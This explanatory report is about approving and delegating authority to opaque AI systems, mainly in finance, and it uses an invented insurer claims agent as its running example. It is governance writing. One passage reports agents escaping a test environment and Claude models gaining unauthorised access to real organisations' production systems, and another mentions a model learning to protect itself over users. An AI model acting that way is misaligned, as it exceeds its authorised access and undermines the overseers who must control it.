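# Signing off AI systems that institutions do not understand: how authority is delegated and what approval should require

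## What sign-off is, and why large AI models strain it

Sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body, the approver, that a system may go into use or have certain powers. Organisations use it to settle, before anything goes wrong, who looked at a system and who accepted the risk of running it. In the United States government, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security authorization to operate* defines it as a management decision in which a senior official authorises a system and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. A companion entry, *authorizing official*, describes the approver as an official who formally assumes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. An approver therefore does more than give an opinion that the system works.

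Banks, hospitals, public agencies and software firms now have to make this decision about large AI models. These models are opaque, meaning nobody can fully explain or predict their behaviour by inspecting them. Whoever signs for one accepts a risk that no colleague or outside expert can fully describe.

Responsibility for such a system usually falls on two organisations. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses it in its own business or public duties, typically adding its own instructions, data and software. The deployer's approver signs off the whole system, although the deployer built only part of it.

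The stakes are higher when the model can act. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as a payments system or a customer database, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, warns that firms use "agent" loosely, sometimes for old rule-based workflows. According to the review, a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

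### Delegating authority to a system

An agent that makes payments needs delegated authority, which is the power to decide or act that an organisation grants to a person or system, within limits and subject to withdrawal. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early pre-draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes what such a grant contains. It starts with someone who already holds the right to act, because no automated system has authority of its own. It should be narrower than the authority of the person who grants it. It ends at a set time, when a task is complete, or when the grantor withdraws it. Revocation means withdrawing a system's authority and stopping it from acting. This is difficult because the software that checks permissions has to receive notice of the withdrawal before the next action, and an action already under way may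 still go through.

Bucci and Lu also distinguish authority from capability. A clerk who knows the password to the payments system understands that she may not pay her cousin, but a software agent with the same password can make any payment the connection allows, and only access controls keep it within the authority it was given. Bucci and Lu add that automated systems do not resolve ambiguity as a human delegate would, by asking or by declining to act. That is too strong for current agents, some of which do stop and ask, but a deployer cannot assume that an agent will ask whenever it should.

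Sign-off of a system differs from action approval, which is permission for one action or output of a system already in use. Mills orders uses of AI by what the person does, from operating the AI as a tool, through planning with it, taking its recommendations and authorising the actions it prepares, to monitoring while it acts within limits set in advance. He calls the person who authorises actions an "approver", but that person gives action approval, not sign-off. The distinction matters most when a firm moves from authorising to monitoring. Having a person authorise each payment limits the damage a bad sign-off can do, but when people only monitor, the sign-off is the last human decision before the system makes a payment.

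### How sign-off works for ordinary software

For ordinary software, sign-off rests on a written specification, tests against it, and a person who accepts whatever risk the tests leave. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a small function that computes tax deductions. Its specification lists the inputs (adjusted gross income and expenses), requires the income to be positive, and points to the part of the US tax code that determines the deduction. A tester can work out the correct deduction for any customer by hand, and the function is wrong if it returns anything else.

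A specification also lets people rely on software whose inner workings they cannot see. Kästner points out that engineers routinely use components without having the source code, because they can test each one against the description of what it should do. So opacity alone did not stop organisations from approving systems in the past. For example, they could buy a closed payroll package and check that the payslips were correct.

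Test results then go to someone with the authority to approve the system. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), which US agencies use for security and privacy risk, a senior official receives an executive summary, the system's security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and a plan of action with milestones. The official decides whether the risk is acceptable and approves or denies the system. NIST says the purpose of this step is accountability. The framework does not cover whether the software does its job well, so an agency needs other evidence for that.

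This description makes ordinary software look somewhat better than it is. Kästner concedes that complete specifications are rare and that engineers routinely work with vague or missing ones. He also notes that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. Large models strain a sign-off process that was already imperfect, and some of the older remedies still apply.

### Why a large model has no specification to test against

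A large model's behaviour comes from training, and programmers do not write down what it should do with each possible input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is a network of simple calculating units, arranged in layers and joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little closer to correct, and the process repeats until the model performs well. Further training then refines it for particular tasks. During this process, the network forms internal patterns that nobody designed.

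Kästner compares the tax example with a second function, which transcribes audio recordings. Its only description is that it returns the words spoken in the audio file, which does not settle how many misheard words are too many, or whether an error in a medical term counts for more than one in a greeting. Developers use machine learning for such tasks precisely because they cannot write the rules. Testers therefore ask whether the model does well enough, on average, on a sample of cases, rather than whether the output is correct.

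According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots and most agents), traditional software testing depends on the same input always producing the same output and on a reliable way of telling a right answer from a wrong one. Machine learning systems meet neither condition. Mills writes that a model may answer similar questions differently, and that a regulated firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

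Developers do publish statements of how they want their models to behave, and these are the nearest thing to a specification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested compliance with 596 prompts covering 225 of its clauses. An automated grader, itself a model, judged that OpenAI's models complied on 72% to 89% of the prompts, with the newer models mostly in the mid to high 80s. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts were also simple, everyday text conversations and left out agentic settings, so a deployer can learn almost nothing from the results about how often an agent will mishandle a payment.

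The documents themselves also have gaps. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers cultivating judgement in its Claude models to imposing strict rules, even though this makes them somewhat less predictable, and that it expects the text to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that forced a choice between values. It found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording in the specifications. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as frequent. If two principles in a document conflict, a tester cannot use it to mark an answer right or wrong.

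A deployer can still specify the software around the model. For example, a payment limit is an ordinary rule, and ordinary tests can show whether the payments system enforces it. But the model's judgement about payments within that limit has no specification.

### Three reasons why an approver may not know

People often say that AI is a black box, and the phrase covers three different situations.

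Sometimes nobody, including the developer, can explain a model. Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. The model might learn a much broader lesson, to put protecting itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. Anthropic offers this as an illustration of its present understanding, without measurements, but it illustrates how a developer can know exactly what behaviour it trained and still not know what else the model learned. A deployer cannot use a contract to obtain an explanation that the developer does not have. The long-run remedy is research into the inner workings of models, which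 is still far from a full account of any large one. In the meantime, a deployer can restrict what the system may do, test it on the deployer's own cases and monitor the results.

In other cases the developer knows something that the deployer does not. Developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues note, and outsiders often cannot check what they do publish. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. System cards are documents in which developers report their tests of a model and the results. The researchers identified 56 claims across three areas of safety, but an outsider could test only 29 of them by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal matters or evaluations that an outsider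 could not repeat. This does not show that either company hid anything, but a customer has to take nearly half of the claims on trust. Because the developer already has the missing information, the remedies are rights to see test results, access for independent evaluators, and legal duties to disclose, rather than better science.

In the third situation, which is the least excusable, the knowledge was available and nobody looked. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of real organisations. Anthropic already held the transcripts, and the search required no advance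 in understanding how models work. Finding the incidents earlier would have been harder than this suggests, because OpenAI's disclosure had shown Anthropic what to search for. OpenAI's own case is less clear-cut, because its engineers had looked, though not far enough. They noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. It helps to have staff with time to read the records and a named person responsible for making sure they do.

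Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar line between systems that people cannot explain and systems that people build faster than they check. They call the second a choice. Confusing the two lets a careless organisation blame the limits of science for a test it never ran. A regulator can make the opposite mistake by demanding a full explanation of a model's decisions when nobody has one. It will probably receive a plausible document and learn little from it.

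### An insurer's claims agent

In an invented example, an approver at an insurer must decide whether to let an agent settle small claims. The agent reads each claim, compares it with the policy, decides what the insurer owes and pays it, up to $2,000 a claim. It handles 44,000 claims a month, or 2,000 a working day. If it paid the maximum on every claim, the insurer would pay out $4 million each working day. Actual losses would be far smaller, but even an error rate of 1% would mean 20 wrong decisions a working day and 440 a month. Mills lists paying a claim, along with extending credit and upholding a complaint, among the consequential decisions where controls matter most.

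The limit of $2,000 protects the insurer against large overpayments. It does nothing for a claimant whose valid claim the agent refuses. The approver therefore has more to settle than a sum of money:

- whether the insurer needs an agent at all, or whether software that recommends a payment to a claims handler would do;
- which laws and supervisory rules apply, and what they require before the first payment;
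- what the developer must disclose about the model, and what the insurer must find out for itself;
- how many test claims, and of what kinds, would justify a yes;
- whether the agent may refuse claims as well as pay them, and whether a daily total should back up the limit on each claim;
- which decisions a person must approve first, and which ones people will only sample afterwards;
- who can stop the agent, and how quickly, given that half a day's delay lets about 1,000 more claims through;
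- which changes to the model, its instructions or its tools cancel the sign-off;
- who compensates a claimant after a wrong decision, and which named person answers for it.

Suppose the insurer discovers after three months that the agent underpays people who write poor English. The claimants have lost the same money whatever the cause, but what the insurer has to fix depends on the cause. If no one could have predicted the problem from the model, the approver should ask whether the agent's powers were too wide for an untested population. If the developer had seen the same weakness in its own tests, the insurer needs a better contract. If complaints had been piling up in an inbox since the first week, the insurer needs to make sure someone acts on them.

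The process begins when someone proposes the agent or simply starts to use one, before the approver hears of it. The applicable rules then determine what the insurer must show, and the insurer gathers evidence from the developer and from its own tests. If the approver says yes, the insurer sets the agent's powers, and people or other software check its actions while it runs. The developer separately decides whether to release the model, and the insurer has to revisit its evidence each time the model changes. When a claimant suffers harm, the insurer, the developer and perhaps a court have to work out who is responsible, largely from whatever records the earlier steps produced.

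## How AI systems come into use, with and without approval

An organisation can only sign off the AI systems it knows about, so many organisations have an intake process. Someone asks to use a system, the organisation records it and assesses its risk, and the request goes to a person with the authority to decide. However, a good deal of AI comes into use without going through intake.

### From request to approver

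A request usually starts with an employee who wants a tool or a manager who wants to automate a task. Hurley, who interviewed technology managers and consultants for the trade publication IT Brew, reports that an IT administrator tends to handle the request in a small business, while in a large one it goes from the employee to a manager and then to the IT team. Thiago Ferreira, one of the consultants, advises firms to publish a list of approved tools. He says most requests end there because the employee finds something suitable on the list.

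The reviewer's other questions are about data and value. Dave Shanker, who runs a consulting firm, told Hurley that he checks where the data goes, whether the vendor trains on it and who is liable for its use. For an agent, he also asks what it can access, what it can do without a person's approval and how much damage it could cause. An insurer that asked only about data would miss the claims agent's main risk, its power to pay or refuse claims. Hurley's interviewees describe good practice, and several sell advice on it, so their accounts do not show how many firms ask these questions.

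The organisation then adds the system to its inventory of the AI it uses. It first has to decide what counts as one entry. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from the Bank's forum with industry on AI, record a complaint that firms define an AI use case inconsistently. Members also noted that most uses combine several models and components, which can change independently. If the insurer lists only the language model, the inventory will omit the agent's instructions, access to customer records and connection to the payments system. An entry is more useful if it describes the whole system and gives its owner, powers and next review date. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map their exposure through suppliers too, since a supplier may depend on AI.

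The next step is assigning a risk tier, which groups systems by how much scrutiny they need. Consortium members said that banks often class generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) as high risk under their model-risk rules, and one member questioned whether complexity alone should decide the tier. It should not, because a model that summarises meetings may be as opaque as one that pays claims, but its mistakes do far less harm. When firms rated their uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose kind, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), they rated 71% as low in materiality and only 12% as high. Putting every generative system in the top tier would subject meeting summaries to the same level of scrutiny as claims payments.

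The tier should determine who approves a system. At Shanker's firm, the chief information officer has the final say and the security team can veto. Andy Boettcher, another of Hurley's interviewees, would leave the decision to an expert within the IT team. Either arrangement suits a meeting summariser. But an IT expert who can judge data security usually has no authority to accept the risk that an insurer will wrongly refuse claims, so the claims agent needs an approver from another part of the firm.

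### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires that a system's tier determine who approves it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal institutions use in administrative decisions, those affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only support such a decision, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official accept whatever the software recommends.

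Before the system goes into production, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, covering topics such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own requirements. In April 2024 the main requirements were as follows.

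| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; often reversible and brief | None | The system | Nobody |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system | Nobody |
| III | High; can be difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head |
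| IV | Very high; often irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out revisions dated November 2024, so a department should check the current wording before relying on these rows.

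"Nobody" in the last column means the directive requires no separate approval to operate. The programme official must still test for bias and monitor results. At Levels III and IV, the directive requires senior approval as well as a human decision-maker.

The questionnaire is the weak point because the official whose programme would use the system is also responsible for the answers that determine whether it needs higher approval. A score just below Level III spares the programme both the deputy head's approval and the requirement that people make the final decisions. Publication and peer review limit the temptation to score low. The department has to publish the assessment, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review. But if the official's answers put the system at Level I, it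 avoids peer review, and sceptics have only the published assessment to examine.

The directive also excludes systems in test environments. An organisation that copies the scheme should state that a pilot counts as production once it decides real people's cases.

### Which level suits the claims agent

The directive does not bind a private insurer, but its levels are useful for assessing the claims agent. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim of up to $2,000, the insurer can usually correct this on appeal within weeks. That suggests Level II, where one expert would review the agent before it could decide claims by itself, and no higher-level approval would be needed.

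That would be too lax for this agent. The Canadian descriptions cover the effects of a decision but not how many decisions might go wrong together. Human claims handlers each make different mistakes, but one agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims before anyone notices a pattern.

Some refusals would also do more harm than Level II allows for. A family that needs the money to repair its heating in January gets little help from a successful appeal in March. At Level III a human would have to make the final decision, so the agent could not run as proposed. It would be better to split the proposal, with payments at Level II and refusals at Level III, so that the agent pays claims and a claims handler decides whether to refuse them. If the agent recommended refusing one claim in ten, handlers would have 200 refusals to decide each working day. The volume is also a reason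 to send the whole system for approval to an executive who answers for both claims costs and the treatment of customers, rather than to the head of the team that asked for it.

### Routes around intake

Often no one makes a request, because no one thinks they are introducing an AI system. A vendor may add AI to software that the organisation bought years ago, so there is no new purchase to trigger a review. Firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey expected "hidden" models of this sort to be among their fastest-growing risks over the following three years. Some firms have a faster approval process for new features from vendors they already use, though Ferreira told Hurley that they should still check what data the feature can access. At the insurer, an update to the claims software might start suggesting settlement amounts, and handlers might start accepting them, without anyone proposing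 to automate claims.

Staff also adopt tools on their own. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* quotes a manager at a large Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the security risk. The manager said that "blocking access doesn't work". More training about the risk would probably not have stopped the uploads.

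A team can build an unapproved agent from individually approved parts. Akeel Mohamed, who handles requests for automated workflows at a property investment firm, told Hurley that the workflows often combine approved tools with new ones, and he reviews each combination for cost, value and data security. Where no one has that job, a claims analyst could connect an approved language model to an approved payments tool without anyone approving the resulting agent. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has found firms with no formal process for approving AI uses, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

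Even an approved agent can end up without an owner. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They argue that organisations give up control one delegation at a time, and they want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow. Listing an owner in an inventory helps only while that person still has the job. When the owner leaves, the organisation needs to transfer the agent to someone else or withdraw the agent's authority.

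### How much AI runs without approval

Most figures on unapproved AI come from surveys sponsored by technology companies, which gain when customers worry about control. These figures therefore give only a rough idea of the problem.

In November 2026, the consultancy Avanade released a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, conducted by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Help Net Security reports that 31% said people were using unapproved tools, 32% believed people used AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

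In Avanade's survey, between 54% and 59% of managers said, for each of five kinds of AI, that their systems could act without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. The question combines two very different things, since a system that acts within fixed rules without routine review may be well controlled. One of the five kinds was robotic process automation, which usually means ordinary scripts that copy data between programs, and its figure was 56%, about the same as the others. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many companies let opaque models make decisions alone.

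In another sponsored study, FT Longitude, Microsoft and SAS, which sells software for governing AI, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 92% had at least one language model developed or running outside formal governance. That could be a credit model or a chatbot that one department uses to draft emails. Some 63% said they would be willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than one they could explain.

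Readers may also see the claim that 82% of organisations have found unapproved agents. It deserves no weight unless anyone citing it can name the sample, the sponsor and the question asked. The banking study does not support it. The two 82% figures in that study are the share of banks that used generative AI in decision-making and the share that lacked fully operational governance for their models.

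Regulators' surveys are more careful. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series run with the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full survey. Of the 196, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. An insurer that let an agent settle claims would be giving it much more authority than most of these firms expect to give theirs.

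Hong Kong's securities regulator found a much lower figure for agents. In its survey of 20 large institutions and 78 of their local affiliates, 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The firms differ, and they probably also count different things as agents, so these figures are not a safe basis for ranking countries or industries.

In all these surveys, managers can report only what they know or suspect, so the results miss the systems that matter most here, the ones managers have not heard of. A manager who answers "no unapproved tools" may run a well-controlled team or may not have looked. The percentages also count managers or firms rather than systems, so a company with one unapproved chatbot counts the same as a company with fifty unapproved agents. To learn more, an organisation has to compare its inventory with network traffic,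 software bills and the accounts that have permission to use its systems. Hurley cites the security company Netskope, which found that the average organisation used eight AI apps, up from six a year earlier, but that figure does not show how many of the eight had approval.

### How well firms understand what they use

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how well they understood the AI they used, whether they had built it or bought it. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". Firms attributed the gaps in their understanding largely to systems from outside suppliers.

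Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 results, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500 adds that for third-party systems that firms rated highly material, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

The two sets of figures do not show whether understanding has improved or declined, because the earlier ones are firms' ratings of their own knowledge and the later ones concern what firms rely on. Both suggest that firms have a weaker understanding of the systems they buy, and firms are buying more of them. Third-party systems rose from 33% of reported uses in 2024 to 39% of reported systems in 2026, and they now make up 53% of the highly material ones.

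The 34% of firms that claimed complete understanding in 2024 may not have been exaggerating, because the most common type of model then was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can be analysed fairly well by specialists. Foundation models made up 17% of uses. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems, and no firm can truthfully claim to understand a large language model completely. The survey figures do not show how many firms that rely on a vendor's assurances had asked to see its test results.

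### The complaint that approval is too slow

In Avanade's survey, 87% of managers said their companies needed to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, and 91% of those managers also wanted approval and monitoring to be more effective. These aims are compatible, because a request can wait in a queue for weeks without anyone examining it.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers, at meetings in late 2025, complained that risk departments remain cautious about AI and may delay its deployment. These departments check the risks that business teams take. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. They suggested that it might come from a shortage of people with AI skills and a wish to show supervisors full compliance.

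Several participants said that validation could not continue in its present form. Validation is testing and critical review of a model by people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. It has traditionally relied heavily on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, and participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits for the system as a whole. They have a commercial interest in quicker approval, but they are right about this, because a review that requires an explanation no one has cannot be completed by giving it more time.

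Slow approval may also lead staff to bypass the process. Shanker tries to give staff at least a first response within 48 hours, so that they do not lose patience and go ahead without permission. Ferreira's rule of thumb is a couple of working days for low-risk requests and two weeks for a full review. The reasoning is plausible, but none of these surveys compares unapproved use in firms with fast approval to that in firms with slow approval.

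A fast lane is safest when entry depends on what the tool can access and do, rather than on how well the firm knows the vendor. Ferreira would admit tools that neither handle sensitive data nor connect directly to company systems. The claims agent does both, so it belongs in full review, and two weeks may well be too short. Each extra week of review would leave another 10,000 claims for handlers to settle as they do now. The insurer would lose the savings from automating those claims, but much of the harm from approving a faulty agent too soon would fall on claimants.

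## What regulators ask for before approval

A full review of the claims agent would take weeks because someone has to gather evidence, and regulators disagree about how much evidence an organisation needs before approving a system. US bank regulators have the most developed procedure. Since 2011 they have advised banks on model risk management, which includes how to approve statistical models that most of a bank's own managers cannot understand.

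### The 2011 guidance for US banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. Its premise was that a bank can lose money because a model is wrong or because people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For instance, a credit model built on data from salaried borrowers may work well for them but poorly when a branch applies it to the self-employed.

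Under SR 11-7, a model's developers explained its purpose, justified its method and data, and tested it. Other people then validated it by examining whether the design and assumptions made sense, which bankers call conceptual soundness, and by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. They also monitored the model once it was in use. The board and senior managers were responsible for governance, meaning the bank's policies, its inventory of models and its rules on who could approve them. The regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year.

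The guidance is best known for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find the flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their reports. If an analyst at the insurer finds that the claims agent underpays for water damage, and the head of claims launches it anyway, her analysis is not effective challenge, even if it is excellent, because she had no power to delay the launch.

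Most of this carries over to opaque models, but the check on conceptual soundness carries over only partly. In a simple credit model, a validator can read the weight given to each factor and question any that look odd. A large language model has billions of weights and no list of assumptions to read, so the validator has to rely more on comparing outputs with outcomes. This is harder for claims than for loans, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults, while the right payment on a claim is itself a judgement. The insurer would therefore need experienced handlers to decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's answers.

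### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a handbook for examiners and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

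The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. It ties the amount of work more closely to materiality, which depends on how much of the business a model affects and what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. The agencies set no fixed interval for reviews.

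Under the guidance, validation still generally comes before first use. However, a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model earlier if it examines the model's limitations more closely, informs the people concerned and adds controls such as limits on use. The guidance does not specify who may decide that a need is urgent. If the manager who wants the model makes that decision, use before validation could become routine.

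Two passages in the guidance would help a bank with an opaque model. When validators cannot practically review the model's underlying theory, they may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. When a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and performance, and monitor its results. Neither passage covers generative or agentic AI, where banks most need the help, because a footnote excludes both from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management.

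Banks have detailed advice on approving a credit scorecard, which specialists can analyse thoroughly, but only a footnote on approving an agent that nobody can fully explain. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, suggests more charitably that the agencies left these systems out because they change too fast for any fixed framework. That explanation fits the footnote better than the idea that the agencies meant to exempt the systems from control, but it doesn't help an approver decide which tests would be enough.

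In spring 2026, the OCC reported that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC listed lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties.

SR 26-2 also has limited force as an enforcement tool. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation therefore has to show that skipping it was unsafe, which is much easier after a loss than before one.

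### What examiners ask in the meantime

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to issue a request for information asking the industry how banks use AI, including generative models and agents. Such a request collects evidence and imposes no rules. The agencies appear not to have published it by late November 2026. The FDIC has issued its own request, but it is about IT examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Among other things, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments.

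Meanwhile, examiners have been questioning individual banks about AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that by October the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on AI agents, how they approve and record the agents' actions, and how they would shut an agent down.

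State supervisors may start by checking whether a bank knows what AI it uses. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, an institution that says it uses no AI could still have to produce its software inventories, list of approved tools and records of recent platform changes. Those records might reveal AI that a vendor added in an update, which supervisors would miss if they simply asked about AI.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence" in the framework, a term that federal agencies adopted after an executive order in October. The term covers everything the government previously called AI, regardless of how capable the system is. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

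The main principle of the OCC's framework is that controls should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from Tier 1 for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances to Tier 4 for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2.

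The claims agent would probably belong in Tier 1, the strictest, if a bank ran it. Canada's descriptions suggested only Level II, but the OCC also counts the system's autonomy. If the agent only recommended payments to a claims handler, it would look more like the underwriting example in Tier 2.

The OCC also considers whether someone can trace an output to a reason that meets the bank's legal duties. For example, US lenders must give applicants their reasons for refusing credit. Asking for such a reason is more realistic than asking for an explanation of the model's inner workings, but a language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision.

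The OCC's framework recognises that a single test before launch may not be enough to validate a system when the same question can produce different answers, or when a vendor's update can change the system's behaviour, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The OCC also wants human oversight to be more than a formality. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does.

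The OCC's AI supervisory framework does not formally bind banks. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. The firm nevertheless advises banks to consider whether their controls address the framework's themes. Most large banks will probably do so, because the framework shows what examiners may ask.

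### The Financial Stability Board and the "synthetic employee"

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, addresses insurers and asset managers as well as banks. In its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the FSB offered a "menu" of 12 practices and said it did not intend to set an international standard. Under these practices, institutions would assess how much a use of AI matters and what could go wrong, test its performance accordingly, and arrange suitable human oversight. The draft explicitly covered generative and agentic AI.

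The draft advised institutions to choose a more explainable kind of AI where appropriate and feasible, or else to consider controls that compensate for opacity. An approver can therefore ask whether a simpler model would do the job nearly as well. It might not for claims that arrive as photographs and rambling letters, and the insurer would then have to compensate through testing, limits and review. The FSB's summary of the practice gives no measure of how much of these a given degree of opacity requires.

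The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions and the distinct risks involved. The FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

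These triggers concern action approval, but someone has to choose them before the agent starts work, so the choice should be part of the sign-off. At the insurer, triggers could include a proposed refusal or a claim that depends on disputed policy wording. The agent should not be the only judge of whether a trigger applies. Ordinary software can detect a refusal reliably, but spotting disputed wording takes judgement, and an agent that misreads the policy may miss the dispute.

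The FSB also removed draft advice that institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The original advice had some merit, because an agent, like a new employee, should have a supervisor, a spending limit and access only to the systems its work requires.

Comparing an AI agent to a member of staff is misleading about how much evidence approval requires. A manager who watches a new claims handler deal well with 50 varied claims can reasonably expect her to cope with the next one, because people who can do the hard cases can usually do the easy ones. An agent may settle a complicated claim correctly and then fail on a simple one because the claimant wrote the date in an unfamiliar format. An approver who thinks of the agent as a member of staff may ask for too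 few tests and assume it has common sense that nobody has tested.

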